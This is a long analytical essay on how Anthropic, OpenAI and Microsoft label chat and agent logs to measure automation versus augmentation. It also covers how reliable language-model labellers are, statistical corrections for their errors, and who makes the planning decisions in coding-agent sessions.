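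Whatever the reason newer users automate more, an influx of them will push the automation share up. If they went from 40% to 60% of conversations and nobody changed how they used Claude, the share would rise by about 1.7 percentage points. There may have been such an influx in early 2026, when Anthropic's sign-ups increased and personal use grew from 35% to 42% of conversations. The automation share on Claude.ai still fell by a point, so something must have offset the effect of the new users.

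AI research was among the types of request whose users had been using Claude the longest, and those users iterate most. Chat logs of AI research are therefore likely to look collaborative, regardless of what the same people delegate to agents elsewhere.

### What changed in June 2026

Anthropic conceded the main problem at the start of its June 2026 edition: "Chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people are using AI". A year earlier most use had been conversation, but by then a growing part consisted of long tasks that Claude carried out by itself in Claude Code or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work.

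Anthropic rebuilt its data collection in response. It now samples conversations continuously instead of for one week per edition, and reports chat and Cowork together. A new classifier records what each conversation produced, such as a report, an explanation or a working app, and it found an output of this kind in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. The text gives no overall split between automation and augmentation, and such a figure would not continue the old chat series because the total now includes Cowork conversations.

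The description of the feedback loop pattern has also changed. In the first study it meant mainly passing on results from outside the conversation. By September 2025 the published definition was that users "automate tasks and provide feedback to Claude as needed". In June 2026 Anthropic's example was a person who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Under the first study's definitions that is task iteration, which counts as augmentation. If the classifier's instructions changed along with the description, some conversations have moved from augmentation to automation without any change in user behavior. Task iteration made up about a quarter of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, so the number affected could be large.

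Anthropic also began using the automation share to describe individual people. It surveyed users from April 2026 and linked about 9,700 of them to samples of up to 20 of their own sessions. Those with a higher share of automated sessions thought AI could already do more of their work and expected it to take on more within a year. They were also more optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Delegating may show people what Claude can do, but the results are equally consistent with enthusiasts delegating more. Women's automation share was 7.3 points lower than men's in similar occupations, though women made up only 12% of the linked sample.

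### The AI autonomy rating

The January 2026 edition had already added a measure that comes closer to showing who makes the decisions. Claude reads a transcript and rates how much decision-making the user left to it, from 1 (none) to 5 (an extreme amount). This autonomy rating differs from the five patterns, which describe how the user and Claude take turns. Anthropic gives the example of "Translate this paragraph into French," which counts as automation because it is a directive request but scores low on autonomy because it leaves Claude little to decide.

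Anthropic tested the autonomy rating along with eight other new classifiers. A researcher rated a small set of chat transcripts on which users had submitted feedback, the same kind of sample as in the first study, and Anthropic compared the classifiers' answers with these ratings. For API records it used internal and artificial examples. It reworded or dropped the classifiers that did poorly. The autonomy rating improved substantially when Claude reasoned in writing before answering. Anthropic describes all nine classifiers as "directionally accurate" and warns against treating any of them as exact. A higher score should therefore go with more delegated judgement, but a difference as small as that between 3.4 and 3.5 may not mean much. The report gives no rate of agreement between Claude and the researcher.

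The autonomy rating and the automation share measure very different things. API use is far more automated than chat, yet chat users give Claude more autonomy on average. Experienced users score 3.40 and newer ones 3.42, although their automation shares differ by more than eight points. Software development and managing one's personal life both score about 3.5. The narrow range may mean that most conversations leave Claude a similar amount to decide, or that Claude rates conversations 3 or 4 whenever it is unsure. The average rose by 0.02 between November 2025 and February 2026. The change is statistically significant because the samples are so large, but it is far too small to interpret.

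Anthropic found larger gaps when it compared products in June 2026. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations, and higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output. Anthropic then separated two effects that a combined automation share mixes. About a third of the gap arose because people use Claude Code to make different things, such as apps and websites, which leave more to decide than a translation does. The other two thirds remained when Anthropic compared the same kinds of output. For example, a typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code.

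Opus, Anthropic's most capable model class at the time, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. This difference did not explain the gap between the products, which was still 0.26 points among conversations that all used the smaller Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. People who choose Claude Code may also be more willing to delegate, which the comparison can't rule out.

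For AI research, the autonomy rating can separate cases that the five patterns merge. The label is directive whether the researcher in the first section specifies nine training runs or only asks the agent to find the cause, but the rating should be low in the first case and high in the second. The rating would be less useful for distinguishing the second case from a session in which the agent picked its own problem, because both could score near the top and the scale doesn't measure who set the goal.

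The scoring also assumes that the user is a person. When one agent directs others, it writes their instructions, and detailed instructions leave the receiving agents little to decide. Claude would probably give such a transcript a low score even if no human had made any of the decisions. Anthropic expects these exchanges to become more common and warns that simple classifiers may not be able to interpret them.

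## Other ways of labelling chats: ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot

The Economic Index gives each conversation one label for how the person and Claude interact. OpenAI instead labels each message by what the person wants from it, while Microsoft separately labels the work activity the person is pursuing and the activity the AI performs.

### Asking, doing and expressing

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, worked with a random sample of messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans. Chatterji and colleagues drew it from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model reads one message from a user, with up to ten earlier messages as context, and returns one word. The prompt, which OpenAI has published, defines three categories:

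- **Asking** means looking for facts or guidance, whether to understand something or to decide what to do. One example is "How do I create a budget for this quarter?"
- **Doing** means requesting that ChatGPT perform a task, including any request for output "created primarily by the model", such as a rewritten email or a piece of code.
- **Expressing** covers messages that do neither.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the study, classifies 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. Doing is more common at work, where it makes up 56% of messages according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

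Asking and doing had roughly equal shares in mid-2024, but by July 2025 asking had reached 52% and doing had declined. Some of that decline came from a drop in work messages, which fell from 47% of the total to less than 30% over the study. If work is 30% of messages, the shares above imply that doing makes up about 33% of non-work messages. With the shares of doing within work and non-work messages held fixed, the shift away from work alone would lower the overall share of doing by about four percentage points.

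Anthropic reported the opposite trend over an overlapping period, with the share of directive conversations rising from 27% to 39% between December 2024 and August 2025. Both results can be right, because Anthropic first screens for conversations that might involve an occupational task, while OpenAI counts every message, including the personal ones that were growing fastest.

The main finding of *From asking to doing*, an update OpenAI published in August 2026, is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. This compares work messages with non-work messages, so it isn't evidence of the change over time that the title suggests. The 2025 figures imply a ratio of about 1.7, so the gap has probably widened, but that could mean more doing at work or less doing elsewhere.

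The newest edition, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a programmer moves from ChatGPT to Codex, they disappear from the data, so the share of doing falls even though that person is delegating more. A programmer who moved from Claude.ai to Claude Code would add to Anthropic's API figures.

### The same labels on other people's chats

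Chatterji and colleagues tested their prompts on messages from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who received free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their transcripts. Thoughtful Technologist, whose blog post *How People Use ChatGPT* criticises the method, reports that the sample was 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed. That sample is about the size of Anthropic's first manual check, and too small to show whether a change of a few percentage points in the share labelled "doing" is real.

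The shares found with this scheme depend on whose chats are labelled. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat. Most were labelled doing and a majority concerned work, whereas in OpenAI's global data asking is the largest category and most use is personal. WildChat's users sought out an unusual website for free access, so they probably differ from ordinary users. Ma and colleagues also describe academic activity as work, while OpenAI's prompt refers only to "work/employment".

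Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, totalling 202,590 conversations. With these histories, they could compare each person's first three active months with the last three. Doing fell by 3.0 percentage points and asking by 10.6, while expressing rose by 13.7. So delegation did not grow here either, but asking fell, whereas OpenAI had found it rising.

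The definitions account for some of that difference. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella define expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, whereas OpenAI uses it for messages that are neither asking nor doing. One of the two researchers read 400 conversations labelled expressing and found that nearly all also contained a request. Under OpenAI's prompt, a message that describes a health worry and then asks about a medicine would count as asking. The donors were also mostly young people who do paid online tasks, many of them students, so they may use ChatGPT differently from other users.

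### The user's goal and the AI's action

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's free chatbot, then called Bing Copilot, from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and half came from conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They matched the conversations to O\*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which many occupations share, rather than to its occupation-specific tasks. OpenAI matches messages to the same 332 activities, according to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), while Anthropic matches conversations to tasks.

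To label a conversation, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first describes the user's main goal and the AI's action in the style of O\*NET activities, with four rewordings of each. A program then ranks all 332 activities by how closely their titles resemble these descriptions. GPT-4o works down the ranking 20 activities at a time and labels each one yes or no for whether the user is trying to perform it and, in a separate series of prompts, for whether the AI is performing it. The average conversation matched about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's.

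Tomlinson and colleagues give GPT-4o an example in which a user asks for help with a computer fault and the chatbot suggests fixes. The user's activity is "Resolve computer problems" and the AI's is "Advise others on the design or use of technologies." When a user asks for a spelling check, however, both the user and the AI are editing. In 40% of conversations, the user and the AI had no activity in common.

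A single automation label doesn't fit those conversations, because whether AI augmented or automated work depends on whose work is meant. The person with the computer fault did the repair with help, which is augmentation. The chatbot gave advice that a support technician might otherwise have given, which is closer to automation.

Separate labels for the user's goal and the AI's action also help when a patient asks about diet. The Economic Index usually counts such a chat as augmenting dietitians' work. Microsoft's scheme would label the patient's goal as finding information, and would link only the AI's action to the advice that dietitians give.

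The 40% figure is probably somewhat too high, because GPT-4o labels the two sides separately and can miss a shared activity on either one. Tomlinson and colleagues also report that in 96% of conversations more activities were unique to one side than shared, but this figure means little because shared activities can hardly ever be the majority. With three activities on one side and six on the other, even complete overlap leaves three shared and three unique.

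### From activities to occupations

Tomlinson and colleagues use the two sets of labels to estimate how AI might change each occupation. For occupation *i* they calculate a score

*a*ᵢ = Σⱼ [*f*ⱼ ≥ 0.0005] · *c*ⱼ · *s*ⱼ · *w*ᵢⱼ,

which adds up the occupation's activities *j*. The bracket equals 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of use, and 0 otherwise. The other terms are the share of conversations in which the AI completed the user's task (*c*), the share in which it showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity (*s*), and the activity's importance to the occupation (*w*). They calculate the score once from users' goals and once from the AI's actions. A relatively high score for goals suggests that workers will use AI to help with their existing tasks, and a relatively high score for actions suggests that they will delegate tasks to it.

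By this measure, media and financial occupations lean towards delegation, and food preparation and repair work lean towards assistance. Tomlinson and colleagues also name computer and mathematical occupations among those where workers may use AI to improve what they already do. Anthropic, by contrast, found automation more common in programming conversations than in others. Differences in product and date may explain some of this, since Microsoft's data come from a general chatbot in 2024, but the two companies also measure different things. When a programmer pastes in error messages and asks for fixes, Microsoft's assistance score rises because the user's goal is programming, while Anthropic labels the conversation a feedback loop and counts it as automation.

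Tomlinson and colleagues warn that it "would be a mistake" to conclude that occupations with high action scores will lose jobs and those with high goal scores will gain higher wages. They argue, as Autor did about cash machines, that a technology's effect on employment depends on how businesses reorganise around it. A high action score also does not show that anyone in the occupation delegated anything. If thousands of people ask Copilot for investment advice, financial advisers' action score rises even if no adviser has ever used Copilot.

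### How well the Copilot labels match human ones

Three of the researchers labelled 195 conversations independently. They used 95 to improve the prompts and kept 100 for a final test. On the test set, pairs of people agreed with an average kappa of about 0.51, and GPT-4o agreed with them at about 0.40. Raw agreement was well over 90%, but only because very few activities match any given conversation, so "no" is nearly always the right answer. Tomlinson and colleagues found even moderate agreement encouraging, because people can often argue convincingly either way about whether an activity fits a conversation. They also note that two people who did a similar task for the ChatGPT study reached a kappa of only 0.27.

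The rating of how much of an activity the AI could handle is much less reliable. For the AI's actions, the prompt calls this rating the "automation level" and offers six steps from none to complete. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, GPT-4o's ratings of the AI's actions scored 0.19, 0.04 and 0.28 against the three people. The people scored 0.66, 0.12 and 0.30 against each other. A reader who wants to know how far the AI automated an activity therefore has to rely on the label with the weakest support. The rating also estimates how much of all the work in the activity the AI could do with the ability it has shown, rather than how much of this user's work it did.

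Microsoft has since applied the method to its workplace product. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average of 1.68 activities per conversation in users' goals and 3.26 in the AI's actions. Both numbers are little more than half those for the free chatbot, though the AI's actions still include about twice as many activities as users' goals. Requests at work may be narrower, or the labelling may have become stricter. The counts therefore don't reliably show whether AI now does more or less of the work than in 2024.

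### One conversation under three schemes

The best way to test the three schemes would be to apply them all to one public set of chats. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella come closest to this. They combine OpenAI's categories with Anthropic's label for whether a conversation concerns work, coursework or personal matters, but they don't use the five collaboration patterns. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) matches WildChat conversations to O\*NET tasks with openly available models, so others could extend it. Without a shared test, an invented conversation can at least show where the definitions conflict.

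Suppose the researcher from the first section, whose model had become worse at arithmetic, asks a chatbot what could have caused it. The chatbot lists several possibilities, starting with the learning rate. She asks which learning rates to compare and how many runs she needs, and it suggests three rates with three runs each. She then tells it to write the training script. The script crashes, so she pastes in the error, and once the corrected version works, she thanks the chatbot.

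The table gives the labels that the published definitions seem to require, though a real classifier might choose others.

| Scheme | Likely labels | Who chose the goal? | Who chose the steps? | Who did the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's five patterns | Learning or task iteration, so augmentation | No answer | No answer | Partial answer, from how much she contributes |
| OpenAI's three categories | Two messages asking, two doing, one expressing | No answer | A hint, because she asked for advice | The AI, for the "doing" messages |
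| Microsoft's two sides | Goal: research and programming. Action: advising and programming | Assumes that she did | Partial answer, because advising appears as an AI action | Lists what the AI did in the chat |

If the script had crashed three times instead of once, Anthropic's label would probably change to "feedback loop", and the conversation would count as automation. OpenAI's method would label four of the seven messages as "doing". Microsoft's labels would stay the same, because they record which activities took place, not how many messages each took. The division of decisions would also stay the same, since in both versions she chose the problem, and the AI picked the most likely cause and designed the comparison.

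OpenAI's categories are misleading on this point. The AI made its research decisions in response to the two asking messages, yet Chatterji and colleagues interpret asking as ChatGPT supporting the user's own decisions. The doing messages only had it write and repair code for an existing plan. The label also depends on wording. OpenAI's prompt gives "Produce a project timeline with milestones and risks in a table" as an example of doing, so a request to draft the experimental plan as a table would probably count as doing, while asking how to design the same experiment counts as asking.

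The conflict is sharper for an agent that can run experiments itself. An instruction to carry out nine specified training runs is clearly "doing". An instruction to find out why a model's arithmetic got worse delegates far more of the thinking, but a classifier could reasonably label it "asking" because it requests information. A rise in "doing" could then mean that researchers were giving agents more detailed orders, and a rise in "asking" could mean that they were leaving more of the research to the agents.

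Microsoft's scheme would do better here, because the open-ended version should add activities such as planning and analysis to the AI's side. But it can't show that an agent chose its own problem. GPT-4o has to describe "the main goal that the user is trying to accomplish", so it would attribute the agent's choice to whoever wrote the standing instruction. Even with a human user, the goal depends on how broadly one describes it. In one of Microsoft's prompts, a person who wants a research paper spellchecked has the goal of editing a document, while in another the same person's overarching goal may be to write research papers.

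## How reliable a language model's labels are, and how to correct for their errors

Every scheme described so far depends on a language model reading transcripts correctly, but the published checks of this covered only 150 conversations for the first Economic Index, 149 for ChatGPT and 100 for Copilot. Other researchers have run much larger tests of models as labellers and found that a model can agree with people on most individual texts and still give a wrong result for the whole collection, because its mistakes tend to go in the same direction.

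### How often the choice of model changes a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 37 labelling tasks from published social science that already had human labels, such as sorting sentences from British party manifestos into economically left-wing and right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts, with five to seven versions of the instructions for each task, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with the human labels and once with a model's. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Anthropic's finding that women automate less than men also compares how often one label occurs in two groups.

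A model's labels counted as misleading if they showed a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, or if they failed to show or reversed a difference that the human labels did show. The overall error rate is the average of the rates for cases where the human labels showed no difference and cases where they did. It was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, compared with 53% for random labels. Labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o showed a false difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels failed to show it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

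Accuracy on individual texts gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels scored 93% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and still led to the wrong conclusion for half the hypotheses. This can happen when the few mistakes fall mostly on one of the two groups being compared. The wording of the instructions mattered little on average, but a researcher who tried several models and wordings could nearly always find a combination that gave the desired answer. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues therefore advise researchers to fix the model and the instructions in advance and to report every version they tried.

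These rates are probably too high for a study run today. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and many of the datasets contain only a few hundred texts, so a few changed labels can determine whether a result is statistically significant. That is unlikely in the Economic Index, which uses a million conversations at a time, but a large sample does not remove consistent bias in the labels.

*The Delegation Divide* (2026) shows how big such a lean can be. Its index measures the share of the world's working time that goes on tasks people could hand over to AI agents, based on ratings of the tasks by two of Anthropic's models. The share was 35.3% by Sonnet's ratings and 51.4% by those of the smaller Haiku. Each model gave stable answers when the researchers repeated the question, so asking again would not have exposed the lean. The researchers had decided beforehand to take the lower rating wherever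 the two models disagreed, which gave a headline figure of 35.2%. Taking the higher rating would have given about 51%.

### Which labels are hard

Language models are most reliable when they label concrete events. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a language model labelled each action that coding agents took on two standard programming benchmarks. Three people then labelled the actions in 200 of the runs, and 94.2% of their more than 15,000 labels matched the model's.

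Labelling the purpose of a chat is somewhat harder. One of the two researchers in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study labelled 194 ChatGPT conversations as work, coursework or personal without seeing the model's answers, and matched the model on 88%. The researchers had first dropped ambiguous conversations, which raises agreement. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports a similar check of labels for the part of life each chat belonged to, such as work or leisure. One of its two human reviewers agreed with the model more often than with the other reviewer.

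Agreement falls further when the label describes how a person and a model interacted. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), raters chose among four outcomes for a chatbot's claim after a user had disputed it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people and a classifier sorted 100 messages to a chatbot into collaborative and directive, a distinction close to the one between augmentation and automation. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people and a model judged whether chats had completed the user's task. The table gives Cohen's kappa, or a version of it for three raters.

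| Study | What the label describes | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* | An agent's actions | – | 0.93 |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Work, coursework or personal | – | 0.82 |
| *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* | Part of life the chat served | – | 0.74 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | What became of a disputed claim | 0.54 | 0.52 |
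| *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* | Collaborative or directive message | 0.51 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | Whether the task was completed | 0.25 | 0.12 and 0.29 |

The collaborative or directive label is the closest to the distinction between automation and augmentation, and the classifier did worse on it than people did. The classifier's agreement with people also varied by task, from 0.20 for making images to 0.40 for writing outreach messages. Its error rate could therefore change if people start using a chatbot for different tasks.

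The low agreement figures for task completion come partly from a gap in the definitions. The two people disagreed mostly about chats without a real task, in which the user said "Hi" and the model offered help. One person called these complete and the other did not. The sample also contained far more of the rare labels than ordinary traffic does. After correcting for that, the researchers estimated that one person would agree with the model on 72% of all conversations and the other on 81%, up from 52% and 39% in the sample.

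Raters also disagree about human-AI interactions outside chat logs. In *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026), six language models and two people labelled trials of medical AI by how doctors and AI systems worked together. On average, 7.6 of the eight raters agreed on whether the AI served as a tool, but only 4.1 agreed on whether a person was "on the loop", meaning that they supervised without taking part in each decision. In six of 15 trials, the models and the people reached opposite consensuses on whether the AI acted first and a person then responded. The people also answered "uncertain" more often than the models did. Claude seems similarly reluctant to express doubt. Handa and colleagues encouraged it to answer "None" when in doubt, but it did so for only about 4% of conversations in the first index.

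### One set of student chats, labelled three times

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, applied the automation and augmentation labels in an experiment that also recorded what people did next. In spring 2025 they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, and let a random half use AI. A week later everyone took a test and wrote a second essay without AI.

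About 70 students used the ChatGPT accounts provided. In the July 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 4 read each conversation and gave it one of four labels. Automation meant that ChatGPT produced text the student could paste into the essay. Augmentation meant that it explained, answered questions or gave feedback while the student did the thinking. Mixed meant substantial amounts of both. The fourth label was for off-topic chats. In the October version, a research assistant also coded the logs. The table gives shares of the students who used AI.

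| Kind of use | Claude Opus 4 | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 49% | 61% |
| Automation only | 32% | 9% |
| Mixed | 8% | 27% |
| Other | 11% | 3% |

Claude Opus 4 classified nearly a third of the students as simply having the work done for them, while the assistant classified fewer than one in ten that way. Their figures for students who handed over at least some of the writing were much closer, at 40% and 36%. They differed mainly on whether those students also used ChatGPT to understand the topic. The labels also vary by model, with Claude Opus 4 labelling 5% of conversations as mixed and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 labelling 18%.

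The Economic Index has no mixed class and labels each chat by its most frequent pattern. A chat in which a student asks three questions and then requests a full draft is therefore labeled as learning, while one with a single question followed by requests for three drafts probably isn't. It is unknown how much of the index's automation share consists of such mixed chats.

Even so, the first set of labels captured a real difference in behaviour. A commercial detector flagged 54% of the text from users Claude had labelled as automation as AI-written, against 21% for those labelled as augmentation. Automation users also spent about 17% less time reading and searching. While they had ChatGPT, their essays were 0.54 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but a week later they were almost no better. Checking labels against something outside the transcript, as Contractor and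 Reyes did, is more informative than having another rater read the same transcript, but it is rarely possible with anonymous logs.

### When a model judges the work of models

In the Economic Index, Claude labels conversations with Claude. A model might favour its own work or that of similar models, and models that share training methods might share blind spots.

The classroom experiment offers some evidence on whether models favour AI-written text, because both people and a Claude model graded the essays. On a ten-point scale, averaged over five aspects of quality, the human graders rated the essays of students with access to ChatGPT 0.08 points higher than the others, and Claude rated them 0.29 points higher. In the second round, when nobody had AI, the two gaps were 0.30 and 0.31. Claude was therefore more generous than people only when some of the text came from a chatbot, which suggests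 a preference for machine prose, but the uncertainty in each estimate is larger than the difference between them. Contractor and Reyes also note that their human graders may have known too little about subjects such as gene editing, in which case Claude may have noticed real improvements that people missed.

Favouritism should matter less for the five collaboration patterns, which describe the user's behaviour, than for ratings of whether Claude succeeded. It could matter a lot for a label of whether the person or the AI led a piece of research.

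The evidence on shared blind spots is mixed. Contractor and Reyes asked students how AI affects learning and had Claude Opus 4.8 code the written answers, then repeated the coding with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 matched Opus slightly better than Sonnet did, at 0.88 against 0.85 for the ideas in each answer. On whether a student described AI as automation or augmentation, the models from the two companies agreed 85% of the time. Two smaller OpenAI models did worse, so capability seems to have mattered more than which company made the model. But students wrote these answers, so the test shows little about how models label text written by other models. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that their labels are accurate, as the clinical trials show.

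### Correcting a measured share

An analyst who knows a classifier's error rates can use them to work back from the measured share of automation to the true share. Epidemiologists do the same when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

Let *s* be the true share of automation. The classifier recognises a fraction *Se* of the automated conversations. Of the others, which make up 1 − *s*, it correctly labels a fraction *Sp* as augmentation, and so calls the remaining 1 − *Sp* automation by mistake. The measured share *p* adds the correct and the mistaken automation labels:

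*p* = *s* · *Se* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *Sp*).

Multiplying out gives *p* = *s*(*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + 1 − *Sp*, and therefore

*s* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Handa and colleagues measured an automation share of 43%. The table shows what the true share would be under three pairs of error rates assumed for illustration.

| *Se* | *Sp* | True automation share | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
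| 0.907 | 0.907 | 41% | 90.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 35% | 88.5% |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 47.5% | 90.3% |

The three classifiers are about equally accurate, but the true share ranges from 35% to 47.5%, depending on which kind of mistake each classifier makes more often. The human check of the first index can't be used to distinguish them, because it gives only one accuracy figure for all five patterns.

With 150 conversations in that check, overall accuracy is uncertain by about five points either way. *Se* and *Sp* are more uncertain because each depends on only part of the sample. If 65 of the conversations were automation and 85 augmentation, *Se* would be uncertain by about seven points and *Sp* by about six. For a corrected share of 41%, the true share could then be anywhere from about 36% to 47%. Most of the changes in the chat series are smaller than that.

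Correction matters most when the category being counted is rare, as AI-directed research would be when it first appears. Suppose that 1% of a company's research sessions are AI-directed, and that a classifier correctly flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 5.9% of all sessions, and about 85% of those will be false alarms.

### Why a trend needs constant error rates

If *Se* and *Sp* stay the same, the formula implies that a change in the measured share equals the true change multiplied by *Se* + *Sp* − 1. With both at 0.907, a true rise of ten points appears as a rise of about eight. A weak classifier can understate the change much more. When a rater and a classifier both split their labels evenly, *Se* + *Sp* − 1 equals Cohen's kappa. The collaborative or directive classifier had a kappa of 0.20 for image-making, so in that case a true rise of ten points would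 appear as a rise of two.

If the classifier's error rates change, even the direction of a measured trend can be wrong. Suppose the true automation share stays at 40%. A classifier with *Se* and *Sp* both at 0.92 would measure 41.6%. A replacement that is nearly as accurate, with *Se* at 0.95 and *Sp* at 0.87, would measure 45.8%. The measured share would rise by about four points with no change in behaviour, the same size as the jump that Anthropic traced to its change of labelling model in August 2025.

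When the labelling model changes between two periods, relabelling the old logs with the new model gives both periods the same labeller. This is possible only if the company has kept the logs, and it doesn't correct for changes in the conversations themselves. A classifier that labels short chats accurately may misread long agent sessions, so if those sessions become more common, the same model's error rate can change from one year to the next.

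As a second safeguard, the analyst runs every new classifier on the same set of hand-labelled conversations, estimates its *Se* and *Sp*, and uses them to correct each period's share. The set has to be far larger than 150 conversations, and it needs new ones in each period, because a set from 2024 contains nothing like the work people now give to agents.

### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

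A more flexible method is prediction-powered inference, which skips the error rates and measures the lean itself. The analyst has a model label all the logs, draws a random sample of them and has people label that sample too. The estimate is

*s* = *p* + (*h* − *m*),

where *p* is the model's automation share over all the logs, *h* is the share in the sample according to people, and *m* is the share in the same sample according to the model. The bracket is the model's average error, and adding it removes the lean, whatever its cause.

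Suppose that a model labels 43% of a million conversations as automation, including 430 of a random sample of 1,000. People label 400 of the same 1,000 as automation. The model's share in the sample is 3 points higher than the human share, so the corrected estimate for the million is 40%. If the model's labels differ from the human labels on 90 of the 1,000 conversations, the margin of error is about 1.9 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give a margin of 3 points, and it would take about 2,700 of them to match the combined method. If the labels differed on a third of the conversations, this simple version would do worse than using the human labels alone, so some versions give the model's labels less weight when they are unreliable.

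Baumann, Röttger and colleagues tested two related methods designed for comparisons between groups. Design-based supervised learning corrects the model's label wherever a human label exists, and scales up that correction to account for the texts nobody checked. Confidence-driven inference has people label mainly the texts the model probably got wrong, then adjusts for this uneven selection. Both methods reduced false positives to the expected level, but they missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. Using a hundred human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time. Mixing human labels with a model's without correction gave them 30% to 40% of the time, because a few correct labels do little to offset many biased ones.

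All these methods require every log to have a known chance of being read by a person. The Economic Index does not meet this condition, because Anthropic's staff are allowed to read only conversations with user feedback, and no formula can show how accurately the model labels the rest. Anthropic could ask a random set of users for permission to read their chats, or pay for them as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did.

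People would also have to settle what the labels mean, because the corrected share estimates how the human labellers would have classified all the logs. If the correction had used labels from Contractor and Reyes' research assistant, it would have moved Claude Opus 4's 32% for pure automation in the student chats towards 9%. Labels from an assistant with a stricter definition of "mixed" would have led to a different estimate.

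## Coding-agent sessions: who plans and who executes

A person working with a coding agent may type a few messages while the agent takes dozens of actions. The five collaboration patterns describe the person's side of an exchange, so they fit these logs badly.

Anthropic's April 2025 study of coding classified 79% of Claude Code conversations as automation, compared with 49% of those on Claude.ai. That left the automation share for Claude Code little room to grow. The share would barely change if people began leaving many more decisions to agents, because dictating every change and handing over a whole project can both count as automation.

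### Nine kinds of work

A year later, Anthropic took a different approach in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, dated October 2025 to April 2026. A model reads each transcript and first picks one of nine "work modes", the activity that best describes the session's goal. Anthropic reports some of the modes in pairs.

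| Work mode | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Building something new | 25% |
| Fixing something broken | 26% |
| Testing code; orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines | 5% |
| Operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it | 17% |
| Understanding an existing system; planning a change | 14% |
| Analysing data; writing presentations and other documents | 13% |

Fixing fell from 33% to 19% of sessions over the seven months, operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and analysis and writing together doubled to about 20%. The modes describe the purpose of a session but not who was in charge of it. In a planning session, the user may dictate the plan or ask Claude to come up with one. AI research has no mode of its own, so an experiment could count as building, operating or analysing, depending on which part took up most of the session.

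### How the classifier divides the decisions

A second classifier lists all the meaningful decisions in a session and sorts them into planning and execution decisions. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run. The classifier attributes each decision to the user or to Claude, which gives the user's share of planning decisions and of execution decisions for each session. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

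The researcher from the first section, whose model had become worse at arithmetic, orders nine specified training runs in one version of her session and only asks the agent to find the cause in the other. A classifier following Anthropic's definitions might produce this list.

| Decision | Kind | Nine specified runs | "Find out why" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate the drop in arithmetic | Planning | Researcher | Researcher |
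| Suspect the learning rate first | Planning | Researcher | Claude |
| Compare three rates, three times each | Planning | Researcher | Claude |
| Rule out the learning rate and turn to the data | Planning | Researcher | Claude |
| How to write the training script | Execution | Claude | Claude |
| How to repair the crashed run | Execution | Claude | Claude |
| **Researcher's share of planning** | | **100%** | **25%** |

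Both sessions would probably count as directive under the five patterns, but their planning shares differ clearly. This makes planning share the most useful measure so far of whether AI is directing research.

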